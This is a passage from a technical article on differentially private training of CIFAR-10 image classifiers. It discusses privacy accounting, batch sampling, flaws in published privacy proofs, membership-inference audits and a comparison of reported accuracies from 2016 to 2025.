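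where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting δ = 10^-5 gives an ε of about 7.4. The table repeats the calculation for the ε = 1 settings from the same paper.

| Settings | Moments accountant | Rényi, newer conversion | Numerical (Gaussian approximation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 9.4, 2,000 steps | 8.75 | 8.00 | 7.4 |
| σ = 40, 906 steps | 1.21 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

These differences affect accuracy. The WRN-16-4 from the same paper gained 2.5 points between ε = 6 and ε = 8, or 1.25 points per unit of ε. At that rate, switching from the Rényi to the numerical accountant and reducing the noise until ε returned to its original value would gain about 0.7 points, and switching from the moments accountant would gain about 1.7. If a paper changed its accountant along with its method, this gain could be wrongly attributed to the method.

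The gap between Rényi and numerical accounting is larger when the noise is small and each image rarely enters a batch. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with σ = 0.5, a sampling rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 steps and δ = 10^-6. Rényi accounting gives an ε of 3.43, and numerical accounting gives 1.96.

Each of these values is a valid upper bound, but a fair comparison requires the same accountant for both runs. Anyone can rerun the accountant if the papers state σ, the sampling rate, the number of steps and δ.

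### Shuffled batches

All of these values assume Poisson sampling, in which each image enters each batch independently. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset, cuts it into batches of equal size and works through them in order. De and colleagues also shuffled, and computed ε as if they had used Poisson sampling, according to Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*. (Two people, Borja Balle and Jamie Hayes, are authors of both papers.)

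Shuffling can be less private than Poisson sampling because the other images may reveal which batch contains the target. Suppose the clipping norm is 1, every gradient is a single number, and batches contain four images. The target's gradient is +1 and all the others are −1. Every batch then sums to −4, except the target's batch, which sums to −2. If a blank record with zero gradient takes the target's place, that batch sums to −3. With little noise, an attacker can identify the batch that differs and ignore the rest, so the random order adds almost no privacy. Under Poisson sampling, the other images enter batches independently of the target, so they don't reveal which batches contain it.

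In the example with σ = 0.5, Chua and colleagues show that ε is less than 1.96 with Poisson sampling but more than 10.99 with shuffling. With neither, ε would be about 11.00.

The best CIFAR-10 results use noise multipliers far above 0.5. Annamalai and colleagues tested 101 combinations of settings from De and colleagues' paper and from a paper on language models. They simulated each combination ten million times in a simplified form of DP-SGD where the attacker chooses every gradient, and calculated how large ε must be to explain the attacker's success. About two-thirds of the settings leaked more than the Poisson analysis allows. The largest discrepancy was for a language model with σ = 0.73, where ε was at least 12.73 instead of 3.00. For De and colleagues' settings on Places-365, a set of scene photographs, ε was at least 13.54 instead of 7.53. For CIFAR-10, the largest discrepancy was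 an ε of at least 6.39 instead of 6.24.

These are lower bounds, so they can't show that shuffling is safe. Shuffling is never less private than using the same fixed batches on every pass, so the ε for fixed batches is an upper bound. With fixed batches, the 81.4% run would have used each image once per pass for about 660 passes, which gives μ = √660/9.4, or 2.7, and ε about 15. The shuffled run's ε is therefore at most about 15, although the simulations suggest that the true value is close to 8.

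*Scalable DP-SGD*, a follow-up by Chua, Ghazi and colleagues later in 2024, measured how the choice between Poisson sampling and shuffling affects model quality. They trained models on 46 million records of ads shown to web users and scored how well the models ranked the ads that users clicked on. At the same σ, the two methods gave similar scores. When each method used the noise that its own accounting requires, with an optimistic estimate for shuffling, Poisson sampling did better at small ε and shuffling did slightly better at large ε. These results aren't for CIFAR-10, but they suggest that a private run can switch to Poisson sampling with almost no loss of accuracy.

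The non-private reference, however, should use ordinary shuffling. In the same experiments, Poisson sampling without clipping and noise did worse than shuffling, probably because it misses some examples. Over one expected pass through the data, about 37% of examples never enter a batch.

How the code shuffles the data also affects how much it leaks. Some programs shuffle only within a small buffer, and others form the batches first and then shuffle the batches. Annamalai and colleagues found batch shuffling in about 290 public code files for ordinary training, 2.6% of those they counted. At a nominal ε of 0.1, their tests showed an actual ε of at least 0.09 with full shuffling, 0.29 with a buffer holding a tenth of the data, and 1.00 with batch shuffling.

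### Adding, removing or replacing an image

The definition of neighbouring datasets has a larger effect on ε than the accountant does. Removing an image moves the clipped sum by at most C. Replacing it with an image whose gradient points the opposite way can move the sum by 2C, which doubles μ. For the 81.4% run, μ rises from 1.56 to about 3.1 and ε from 7.4 to about 17.5. With the stricter settings (σ = 40), ε rises from 0.91 to about 1.96. The usual rule that replacement doubles ε is therefore about right for strict budgets but underestimates the increase for loose ones.

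Chua and colleagues quote a general conversion that turns an (ε, δ) guarantee for removal into a (2ε, δ(1 + e^ε)) guarantee for replacement. With δ = 0.00001, the result is (2, 0.000037) at ε = 1 and (16, 0.03) at ε = 8. The second δ is useless for a dataset of 50,000 images. Recomputing the guarantee from the noise multiplier is much better than converting the published pair.

A reader who misses the difference in definitions can also underrate a method. A method that reports an ε of 7.4 under replacement has an ε of about 3.3 under addition and removal. De and colleagues' WRN-16-4 gained about 10 points of accuracy between ε = 3 and ε = 8, so the reader could underrate the first method by eight or nine points.

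Papers often don't say whether neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one example or by its replacement. De and colleagues define neighbours only as datasets "differing by a single element". The calculation for addition and removal is the one that reproduces their ε of 8.00 from their noise multiplier, so they used that definition.

Some recent papers use a third definition, zero-out, which replaces the image with a blank record whose gradient is zero. With Poisson sampling, zero-out gives the same ε as removal, but it keeps the dataset the same size. Fixed-size batches require this constant size, so Chua et al. and Annamalai et al. both used zero-out to compare shuffling with Poisson sampling.

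### What the program divides by

DP-SGD divides the noisy gradient sum by a batch size. If that divisor is a constant chosen in advance, the division is post-processing and doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that many programs instead divide by a number that depends on the data, while their privacy accounting covers only the noisy sum.

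If the program divides by the expected batch size N·q, where N is the actual number of training images, adding one image to 50,000 makes the divisor larger by one part in 50,000 and the noise in the update smaller by the same proportion. Every weight receives its own noise draw, so somebody who sees an update to a network with millions of weights can estimate the noise level very precisely and work out whether N was 50,000 or 50,001. The leak grows with the number of weights, but the usual ε doesn't depend on that number.

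Dividing by the actual batch size could add a privacy loss of roughly μ ≈ √(2nT)/N, for n weights, T steps and N training images. A WRN-40-4 has about 8.9 million weights, so 2,000 steps would give μ ≈ 3.8, more than twice the 1.56 from the gradients themselves. This estimate assumes an attacker who sees every update and can separate the noise from the gradients, and nobody has demonstrated such an attack at this scale. De and colleagues' update rule avoids this loss because it divides by a fixed B.

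Dividing by the actual size of each batch causes a related problem, because adding an image increases the divisor by one. Wang and colleagues find that the resulting privacy leak grows with the sampling rate. With 60,000 images and a sampling rate of 0.7, their bound for dividing by the actual size stayed close to the usual guarantee, while the bounds for dividing by the expected size were noticeably weaker.

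Opacus users are the largest group affected. According to Wang and colleagues' review of its code, version 0.13.0 divides by the actual batch size by default, versions 0.14 to 1.4 by the expected size, and version 1.5 by the expected size rounded down. Elsewhere the paper puts version 1.0 in the rounded-down group, so the installed code is worth checking. With rounding, adding one training example usually leaves the divisor unchanged and leaks nothing this way, but if it raises the divisor to the next whole number, it leaks more than it would without rounding.

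The researchers also attacked the training steps of four published methods, including Tramèr and Boneh's ScatterNet classifiers, and all four leaked more than their stated guarantees allow. The tests covered only one training step on datasets of four and five images, because the attack requires too much computation on larger ones. For datasets of realistic size, the paper proves a weaker guarantee than the usual one but does not show that the models leak more. An earlier audit by Cebere and colleagues found that Opacus leaked an ε of about 2.5 on small datasets when its accountant gave 1.2, but found no discrepancy on large ones.

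I would not discard existing Opacus results over this. The expected batch size leaks the number of training images, which is already public for CIFAR-10. With that number public, the usual ε still holds for replacing an image with a blank. New runs can easily avoid the leak by fixing the sampling rate and the divisor as constants before accessing the data.

### What the guarantee protects

The meaning of ε also depends on which part of each record is private. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, treat the images as private and the labels as public. They report 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 with a ResNet-18, another standard convolutional network, and list it beside 56.4% for DP-SGD, which protects both (De and colleagues' own summary gives 56.8%). They acknowledge that DP-SGD's protection is stronger. Even so,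 a gain of more than 26 points from making the labels public would be remarkable.

The method adds noise to the network's outputs instead of its gradients. For each image in a batch, the network computes ten class probabilities. The program then draws a random set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution centred between the network's output and a uniform guess. It computes the loss from this random set and the true label, then back-propagates to get the weight gradients, without clipping or adding more noise. The proof covers the random probabilities and treats everything afterwards as post-processing, on the grounds that back-propagation uses only these noised outputs.

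That step is wrong because two images with identical noised outputs can produce different updates. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight connecting input k to output j is eⱼ·hₖ, where eⱼ is the error signal at the output and hₖ is the input value. The noise affects eⱼ, but the program computes hₖ from the raw image. The error signal also depends on more than the noised output, since Rao and colleagues' formula for its average contains the original probabilities.

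A small example shows that the claimed guarantee fails. The theorem covers any network with a softmax output, including a single linear layer on the pixels. Suppose one pixel is 0 in every training image except one. The weights attached to that pixel stay at their starting values until that image enters a batch, so they never change if the image is left out of the training set. In Rao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setup, with 20,000 steps and a sampling rate of 0.005, an image enters about 100 batches on average, and the chance that it enters none is about e^-100. An attacker who knows the starting weights can therefore tell almost with certainty whether the image was in the training set. Including the image raises the probability that the weights change from 0 to nearly 1, which no finite ε permits at δ = 10^-5.

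The networks also use batch normalisation, and the proof doesn't account for the dependence this creates between images. The paper defines neighbouring datasets by adding or removing an image together with its label, which doesn't fit a setting where the labels are public. The natural definition there would replace the image and keep its label.

The model with 82.96% accuracy therefore has no established ε, so its result shouldn't appear in a comparison at ε = 1. Anyone who wants to cite the result should look for a corrected proof first.

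The closest earlier work is by Monir and Ghinita (2024), who also protect images and leave labels public. According to Rao and colleagues, their method clips per-example gradients and adds Gaussian noise at the network's second-to-last layer, and it reached 78.37% accuracy at ε = 4 and 79.0% at ε = 4.46. This description leaves unclear whether the raw image can still influence the weights by another path, so the same check applies. Even if the proof holds, these accuracies belong in a separate column from those of methods that also protect labels.

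Label-only privacy is the converse case, with public images and private labels. A large ε can then mean very little protection. The simplest method, randomised response, keeps each true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 9) and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. At ε = 1 it keeps only 23% of the labels, but at ε = 8 it keeps 99.7%, so about 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels would be wrong. One could then train as usual, with no clipping or gradient noise, and probably lose very little accuracy. The classifier would satisfy label privacy at ε = 8, but its accuracy would not show how much is lost by protecting the images.

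### Proven and measured leakage

Some papers report a measured ε, usually from membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training set. An audit repeats the attack on many models trained with and without the record, then counts the false alarms and misses. If the true guarantee is (ε, δ), then

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − false-alarm rate) / miss rate),

and the same holds with the two rates swapped. Auditors insert cautious upper estimates of both rates, which gives a lower bound on ε at a stated confidence.

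The bound can prove that a claimed guarantee is false, as it did for shuffled training, but it cannot prove that a guarantee is true. In De and colleagues' audit on MNIST at ε = 8, described earlier, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 0.31. That difference alone shows only that ε is at least 0.64. The audit is useful evidence against a serious programming error, but it does not rule out any value of ε between 0.64 and 8.

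Whether a training program passes a privacy audit can depend on the attacker the audit assumes. Annamalai and colleagues audited a small network trained on pictures of clothing, using shuffled batches of 100 and a nominal ε of 1. When the attacker could insert only the target's gradient, the measured ε was below 1, so the program appeared to pass. The measured ε was about 3.5 when the attacker could also insert one gradient into each of the other batches, and 4.06 when the attacker controlled every gradient.

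The number of models also limits how large an ε an audit can detect. With 1,000 models trained with the record and 1,000 without it, even an attacker who never makes a mistake can show only that ε is at least 5.6, at 95% confidence, so an audit of that size could not disprove a claim of ε = 8.

A measured ε for one method is therefore not comparable to a proven ε for another. Attacking both models in the same way is fairer, but the result still depends on how strong the attack is and which records are measured. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five defences that rely on measured privacy alone. Earlier evaluations had understated their leakage by about a factor of ten, partly because they used weak attacks and averaged over all records instead of looking at the most vulnerable ones. None of the five could compete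 with well-tuned DP-SGD with very little noise, a setting that gives high accuracy but a formal ε too large to be meaningful. A paper that claims to beat DP-SGD on measured privacy should include that baseline, not only DP-SGD at ε = 8.

### What a result must state

A private classifier's accuracy can be compared with others when the paper gives these details. The values after each colon are for De and colleagues' 81.4% result.

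- ε and δ: 8 and 10^-5.
- What one record contains, and which parts are private: one image and its label, both private.
- The definition of neighbouring datasets: addition or removal, inferred from the noise multiplier.
- The accountant: Rényi, from TensorFlow Privacy.
- The noise multiplier, expected batch size, number of training images and number of steps: 9.4, 16,384, 50,000 and 2,000.
- How the program forms batches, and what the accountant assumes: shuffling, with ε computed for Poisson sampling.
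- What the program divides the noisy sum by: a fixed batch size.
- Any use of the private data that ε leaves out: hyperparameter tuning, whose privacy cost De and colleagues did not count.
- For a measured ε, the attacker's powers, the number of models and the confidence level: not applicable, because the 8 is a calculated bound.

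## Training the private model from scratch: methods and reported accuracies

In one series of experiments, De and colleagues trained a WRN-40-4 at ε = 8 and measured held-out accuracies of 50.8% with one training recipe and 79.7% with a better one. The same network exceeds 95% when trained without privacy, so the gap is about 44 points with the worse recipe and about 15 with the better one. The better recipe recovers 29 points that might otherwise be attributed to privacy.

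Measuring the gap usefully therefore requires a private model trained about as well as current methods allow. The accuracies below are for models with δ = 10^-5 and a privacy guarantee that covers each image together with its label. Except where noted, the models were trained without real images from outside CIFAR-10.

### Small networks and fixed features

"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy", the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD, reported accuracies of 67%, 70% and 73% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, 4 and 8. These results aren't from scratch, because the network's two convolutional layers were pretrained on CIFAR-100, which the paper treated as public. DP-SGD trained only the fully connected layers that followed. With the same pretrained convolutions and no privacy, the network reached about 80%, so the gap at ε = 8 was about 7 points.

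If a chart of from-scratch results starts with that 73%, accuracy appears to decline over the next few years. Six years later, the best from-scratch accuracy that De and colleagues could find for any ε up to 8 was 71.7%.

Much of the work in between looked for networks that tolerate clipping and noise. Papernot and colleagues (2021) changed the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs max(0, x) and has no upper limit, so activations and gradients can grow during training, and clipping then removes more of each gradient. A tempered sigmoid,

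s / (1 + e^(−Tx)) − o,

always stays between −o and s − o. With s = 2, T = 2 and o = 1 it is the familiar tanh function. A shallow convolutional network with these activations reached 66.2% at ε = 7.53.

Tramèr and Boneh avoided training most of the network. Their ScatterNet filters an image with wavelets (small wave patterns at several scales and orientations), takes the magnitude of each response and averages it over a neighbourhood. It also filters the magnitudes again to pick up more complex texture. Because the filters are fixed, computing the features uses none of the privacy budget, and DP-SGD trains only the classifier that takes them as input. With a small convolutional network as the classifier, they reached 60.3% accuracy at ε = 1, 67.2% at ε = 2 and 69.3% at ε = 3.

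De and colleagues think the ScatterNet does well at small ε because it needs few updates. A small ε allows only a short or very noisy training run, and a classifier trained on good fixed features can get close to its best accuracy in a short run. But the features can't adapt to the images, so the ScatterNet stops improving at a fairly low accuracy.

Two other groups did slightly better with larger budgets. Dörmann and colleagues (2021) reached 70.1% at ε = 7.42 with a shallow network, and Klause and colleagues (2022) reached 71.7% at ε = 7.5 with a nine-layer residual network. (Tang and colleagues list the second figure as 71.5%.)

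All of these networks are small by the standards of ordinary image classification because DP-SGD adds more noise to larger ones. It adds noise to every weight's gradient, so for n weights the noise vector has a length of about σC√n. In the run that later reached 81.4%, σ was 9.4 and the network had about 8.9 million weights, so the noise had a length of about 28,000C. The sum of the 16,384 clipped gradients can have a length of at most 16,384C, so the noise was longer than the signal at every step. Several groups concluded from this growth in noise that large networks would do badly.

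This comparison doesn't account for the direction of the noise. The noise spreads over millions of directions, and its standard deviation along the gradient is only 9.4 times C. The rest of the noise moves the weights in directions that probably matter much less to the loss, which may be why large networks turned out to train well.

### From 50.8% to 79.7% at a fixed ε

For their experiments with the recipe, De and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation and trained a WRN-40-4 on the other 45,000 at ε = 8. They tuned the learning rate and the noise multiplier on the validation images and fixed the clipping norm at 1. They then used a privacy accountant to calculate how many steps each run could take. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

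| Change | Validation accuracy | Gain | Training accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline: no normalisation, batches of 256 | 50.8% | | 51.2% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% | 15.5 points | 67.9% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% | 3.7 points | 73.4% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | 1.2 points | 74.7% |
| 16 augmentations per image | 78.4% | 7.2 points | 79.4% |
| Parameter averaging | 79.7% | 1.3 points | 81.5% |

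**Group normalisation.** The baseline is a Wide-ResNet with its batch normalisation layers removed, because they invalidate the privacy proof. In a 40-layer network without any normalisation, the signal can grow or fade from layer to layer, which makes training difficult even when no noise is added. Each residual block adds a correction f(x) to its input x, and group normalisation layers inside f keep the correction from becoming too large relative to the input. De and colleagues describe this placement as crucial for deep networks.

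**Larger batches.** DP-SGD adds noise once per batch and then divides by the batch size, so a larger batch dilutes the noise. It also raises the sampling rate, so the same ε requires a larger σ. When batches are small, the dilution outweighs the increase in σ. For 2,000 steps at ε = 8, the Gaussian approximation from the previous section gives σ ≈ 0.5 for batches of 256 and σ ≈ 2.3 for batches of 4,096, though it is crude for σ as small as 0.5. The batch size grows by a factor of 16 and σ by a factor of roughly five, so the noise in the average gradient falls to less than a third.

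Increasing the batch size from 4,096 to 16,384 requires σ ≈ 8.9, so the noise in the average gradient falls by only about 4%. In a separate sweep on the WRN-16-4, accuracy still rose up to batches of 16,384. Larger batches also average over more images, which makes the gradient itself less variable.

**Weight standardisation** subtracts the mean from the weights that feed each output unit and divides the result by their standard deviation before each convolution, so the scale of a filter can't drift during training. Its gain of 1.2 points is the least certain of the five because it is close to the standard deviation between runs (1.0 points).

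**Augmentation multiplicity.** Ordinary training uses a randomly cropped or mirrored copy of each image. In private training, using one random copy per image lowered accuracy, probably because it makes the gradients more variable and a private run has too few steps to average out the variation. De and colleagues instead computed the gradients for 16 random copies of each image, averaged them, and clipped the average.

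Averaging the gradients of an image's 16 copies before clipping keeps the image's total contribution within C, so the extra copies don't change the privacy calculation. If the program clipped each copy's gradient separately and added up all 16, one image could move the sum by 16C, and the noise would have to be 16 times as large. The only drawback of the extra copies is more computation, since every image now needs 16 gradients.

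Parameter averaging keeps a running average of the weights, updated at each step as w̄ ← βw̄ + (1 − β)w with β slightly below 1, and uses w̄ for the final classifier. Averaging cancels some of the noise from different steps. Because it is post-processing, it does not increase ε. It also cut the standard deviation between runs from 0.9 points to 0.2, which makes small differences easier to measure.

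The size of each gain depends on the changes made before it, so making them in another order would divide the 28.9 points differently. The 7.2-point gain from augmentation may therefore not hold for another recipe.

The training accuracies suggest why these changes help. They never exceed the validation accuracy by more than 3.5 points, so the network is failing to fit its training images in the available training steps, rather than memorising them. De and colleagues therefore looked for methods that fit the training data faster. Weight decay and dropout, which are meant to prevent overfitting, lowered accuracy.

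### Test accuracy from ε = 1 to ε = 8

For the official results, De and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen using the validation images, retrained on all 50,000 training images and took the median test accuracy of five runs. The WRN-16-4 at ε = 8 used batches of 4,096 and 16 augmentations. The WRN-40-4 used batches of 16,384 and 32 augmentations, so its advantage doesn't come from depth alone.

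The WRN-40-4 scored 56.4%, 65.9%, 73.5% and 81.4% at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Accuracy rose by 7.6 to 9.5 points with each doubling of ε and showed no sign of levelling off. The WRN-16-4 was 0.4 points better at ε = 1, well within the variation between runs, and worse at every larger ε. Neither network matched the ScatterNet at ε = 1 or 2.

Soon afterwards, Klause and colleagues combined the same techniques with their own scale normalisation, which adds another normalisation layer after each residual addition. They reached 82.5% accuracy at ε = 8.

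Hölzl and colleagues (2023) built more knowledge about images into the architecture. In their equivariant networks, rotating or mirroring the input changes the features in a predictable way, so the network doesn't have to learn a separate filter for every orientation. Tang and colleagues cite accuracies of 60.6% at ε = 1 and 81.6% at ε = 8 for this approach. It was the first method to roughly match both the ScatterNet at ε = 1 and the WRN-40-4 at ε = 8.

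### DP-RandP: starting from computer-generated patterns

Tang and colleagues kept the WRN-16-4 and most of the recipe just described but replaced the random starting weights. Their method, DP-RandP, first produces abstract coloured patterns using StyleGAN, an image-generating neural network, with random, untrained weights. The WRN-16-4 then learns from these patterns by contrastive learning, without labels or photographs. It learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same pattern and different features to different patterns.

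Private training on CIFAR-10 then starts with 96 steps in which DP-SGD trains only the last layer, a linear classifier, and the features stay fixed. This layer has few weights, so the noise vector is short and the classifier learns quickly. DP-SGD then trains the whole network for the remaining steps (779 at ε = 1 and 2,372 at ε = 8) so that the features can adapt to real photographs. Both stages use the same noise multiplier and count towards one privacy budget.

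Accuracy averaged 72.3% at ε = 1 and 85.3% at ε = 8 over five runs. Comparing variants of the method shows where the improvement comes from.

| Training of the WRN-16-4 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random start (De and colleagues) | 56.8% | 79.5% |
| Synthetic start, whole network throughout | 69.0% | 84.5% |
| Synthetic start, last layer first (DP-RandP) | 72.3% | 85.3% |

The synthetic start adds 12.2 points at ε = 1 and 5.0 at ε = 8, but only 2.8 without noise. It helps private training more because noise and the limited number of steps make edges and textures harder to learn than in an ordinary run. Training the last layer first adds another 3.3 points at ε = 1 and 0.8 at ε = 8.

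At ε = 8, training the last layer for anywhere from 4 to 20 passes through the data made little difference, with accuracy between 85.1% and 85.4%. Using the whole budget on the last layer gave only 64.9%.

A linear classifier can do better than that with richer features. Tang and colleagues trained one on 4,096 features per image from an earlier layer of the pretrained network, and it reached 67.8% at ε = 1 and 57.1% at ε = 0.1. The accuracy at ε = 0.1 is slightly higher than that of the randomly initialized WRN-16-4 at ε = 1. But like the ScatterNet, this classifier has low accuracy even without noise, reaching only 74.1%.

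Part of the 5.8-point improvement at ε = 8 comes from the tighter, numerical accountant that Tang and colleagues used. The DP-RandP run at ε = 8 took 2,468 steps with σ = 2.6 and batches of 4,096. With these settings, the Rényi calculation from the previous section gives an ε of about 8.5. At 1.25 points of accuracy per unit of ε, the tighter accounting contributes about 0.6 points, and the method contributes the remaining 5-plus points.

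The method could probably also exceed 85.3% with a deeper network. Tang and colleagues tried WRN-40-4, which was 0.83 points more accurate at ε = 1, and they say the improvement is generally within 2%. They used the smaller network for their main results because it trains in less than half the time.

### Does DP-RandP count as training from scratch?

Tang and colleagues call it training from scratch, and Mokhtari and colleagues call it the state of the art on CIFAR-10 without extra public data. Both descriptions are correct if "from scratch" means that the network sees no real images except the CIFAR-10 training set.

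The objection is that the network doesn't start from nothing, because it has had 16 hours of pretraining on patterns from a generator that other researchers had already found to work well for real images. In a test with a small AlexNet, an older convolutional network, linear classifiers at ε = 1 scored between 59.3% and 67.8% depending on which kind of synthetic image the features came from. The choice of generator therefore brings in knowledge about photographs, even though the pretraining uses no photographs.

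This is true of every method in this section to some degree. People chose wavelets, convolutions and random crops because they suit photographs. It would be odd to count a ScatterNet as training from scratch but not features learned from random patterns, since neither contains any information about a real image.

The privacy argument for DP-RandP is also sound, though not quite for the reason its paper gives. Tang and colleagues write that the synthetic images cost no privacy because they differ so much from natural ones. The difference is irrelevant. They cost nothing because the program generates them without using the private images, and this would still hold if they happened to look exactly like CIFAR-10. (Choosing a generator by its accuracy on the private data would be another matter, since that is a form of tuning.)

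A from-scratch comparison should include DP-RandP and state its starting point. Somebody who has no suitable public images and wants to know how accurate a private classifier can be should use its figures. A new optimiser that starts from random weights should be compared with the Wide-ResNets of De and colleagues or the 82.5% accuracy from Klause and colleagues, rather than with DP-RandP.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

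Recent papers have mostly worked on the optimiser and the noise, and few of them approach 85.3%.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Initialization*, build on the idea that noise does less damage where the loss is flat, meaning that small changes in the weights hardly affect it. An existing technique looks for such regions by moving the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computing the gradient there, and applying that gradient to the original weights. A private version takes that direction from the previous step's noisy gradient, so the move uses no extra privacy budget.

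In tests on MNIST, they found that flatness is best early in training and then deteriorates, more so as the noise increases. They therefore look for a flat region only at the beginning, with 80% or 90% of the privacy budget, and then switch to ordinary DP-SGD. On a network designed for private training, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 59.4% to 62.8% at ε = 1 and from 68.4% to 70.2% at ε = 3. With a private version of the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent, the method reached 63.3% and 70.7%. The abstract's gain of "over 6%" at ε = 1 comes from a weaker network, which rose from 45.2% to 51.8%.

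These results are well below DP-RandP's, but the method starts from random weights and uses only CIFAR-10. At ε = 1, its 63.3% accuracy is higher than that of the ScatterNet and the equivariant network, but at ε = 3 it only ties with the WRN-40-4 from 2022.

*DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) adapts the Adam optimizer to private training. In ordinary training, Adam gives each weight its own step size by dividing by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In DP-SGD, most of that typical size comes from the added noise, which has the same scale for every weight, so the step sizes become nearly equal and Adam loses its advantage. At each step, DP-MicroAdam updates only the roughly 1% of weights with the largest noisy gradients and saves the rest of the gradient in a buffer. A small but consistent signal builds up in the buffer until it is large enough to be used,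 while the noise tends to cancel.

On a WRN-16-4, DP-MicroAdam reached 71.4% at ε = 8, against 71.0% for DP-SGD in the same experiments and 65.5% for a plain private Adam. At ε = 2 it did worse than DP-SGD, with 50.5% against 52.4%. All these figures are far below the 79.5% that De and colleagues got from the same architecture. A likely reason is that Hudişteanu and colleagues list only the usual random crop and flip, without averaging over 16 augmented copies of each image. Their DP-SGD result at ε = 8 is close to the 71.2% that the WRN-40-4 had reached just before that averaging was added. The main attraction of DP-MicroAdam is that it may need less tuning, since it ran with Adam's default settings and a clipping norm of 1.

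Another approach makes the noise in different steps partly cancel. Suppose training has two steps and each image appears in only one of them. Adding independent noise z₁ in the first step and z₂ in the second, each with variance 1, gives a total variance of 2. Adding z₁ and then z₂ − 0.5z₁ instead gives total noise of 0.5z₁ + z₂, which has variance 1.25. An attacker who sees both steps can use the second to remove some of the noise from the first, so the same privacy guarantee requires 1.25 times as much variance throughout. This raises the total to 1.56, which is still 22% less than 2.

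Gu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD Using Model Curvature*, improve the choice of these correlations. Noise in one step also changes where the program computes the next gradient, by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss. Earlier methods ignored this effect. NoiseCurve, their method, accounts for it and improved on DP-SGD and on earlier correlated noise by 1 to 4 points. They estimate the curvature from TinyImageNet, a public set of photographs, and also pretrain the network on public images. NoiseCurve in its current form is therefore not a from-scratch method, though the principle does not seem to require real photographs.

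One set of results does exceed 85.3%. Rao and colleagues report 88.2% at ε = 4 and 88.6% at ε = 8 with a ResNet-18 trained on no other images. But their method leaves the labels public, and it has no established ε because of the error in its privacy proof.

### The results together

The table lists test accuracy in percent, with the exact ε in brackets where it differs from the column heading. All the networks start from random weights except DP-RandP and the ScatterNet, which has fixed filters.

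| Year | Method | Network | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | ScatterNet (Tramèr and Boneh) | Small convolutional | 60.3 | 67.2 | 69.3 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | Tempered sigmoids (Papernot and colleagues) | Shallow convolutional | – | – | – | – | – | 66.2 (7.53) |
| 2021 | Dörmann and colleagues | Shallow convolutional | – | 58.6 (1.93) | – | 66.2 (4.21) | – | 70.1 (7.42) |
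| 2022 | Klause and colleagues | 9-layer residual | – | – | – | – | – | 71.7 (7.5) |
| 2022 | De and colleagues | WRN-16-4 | 56.8 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 71.9 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| 2022 | De and colleagues | WRN-40-4 | 56.4 | 65.9 | 70.7 | 73.5 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| 2022 | Klause and colleagues, updated | Residual, scale normalisation | – | – | – | – | – | 82.5 |
| 2023 | Hölzl and colleagues | Equivariant convolutional | 60.6 | – | – | – | – | 81.6 |
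| 2023 | DP-RandP (Tang and colleagues) | WRN-16-4 | 72.3 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
| 2025 | Sharpness-aware initialisation with Adam (Wang, Zhu and colleagues) | Designed for private training | 63.3 | 68.1 | 70.7 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | DP-MicroAdam (Hudişteanu and colleagues) | WRN-16-4 | – | 50.5 | – | 62.2 | 67.9 | 71.4 |

DP-RandP is the most accurate method at every ε, by 9 points at ε = 1 and about 3 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, it still trails an ordinary WRN-16-4 by at least 21.7 points. Among methods that don't pretrain on synthetic images, the highest accuracies are 63.3% at ε = 1 and 82.5% at ε = 8. These come from different methods, so a single method's results can understate what is possible at low or high ε.

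The results in the table don't all use the same privacy accountant, so accuracy differences of less than one percentage point mean little. The table may also be missing a higher result, since nobody keeps a complete list of private training results. It is therefore safer to call 85.3% the best well-supported figure as of December 2026 than the record.

### What a run costs

On one A100 GPU, a DP-RandP run with the WRN-16-4 takes about 5.5 hours for the 875 steps at ε = 1. At the same speed, the 2,468 steps at ε = 8 would take about 15.5 hours. Pretraining on the synthetic images adds 16 hours, but only once, because every later run can reuse the features. A WRN-40-4 needs about 12 hours for 875 steps.

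Reproducing the whole DP-RandP row, with five runs at each of six values of ε, would take roughly 300 GPU-hours, not counting tuning. The 81.4% result from De and colleagues takes even more compute. With batches of 16,384, 32 augmentations and 2,000 steps, one run computes about a billion image gradients, equivalent to about 21,000 ordinary passes through the training set. That is more than six times as many as a DP-RandP run at ε = 8, and the network is deeper.

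These compute requirements give people a strong incentive to use smaller batches, fewer augmentations or a single run, which weakens the private model and widens the gap. A faster option is to train only a linear classifier on the synthetic features, which takes about a minute on CIFAR-10 once the features exist. At ε = 1, its accuracy is within 4.5 points of the full method's.

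## Finding out where the accuracy is lost

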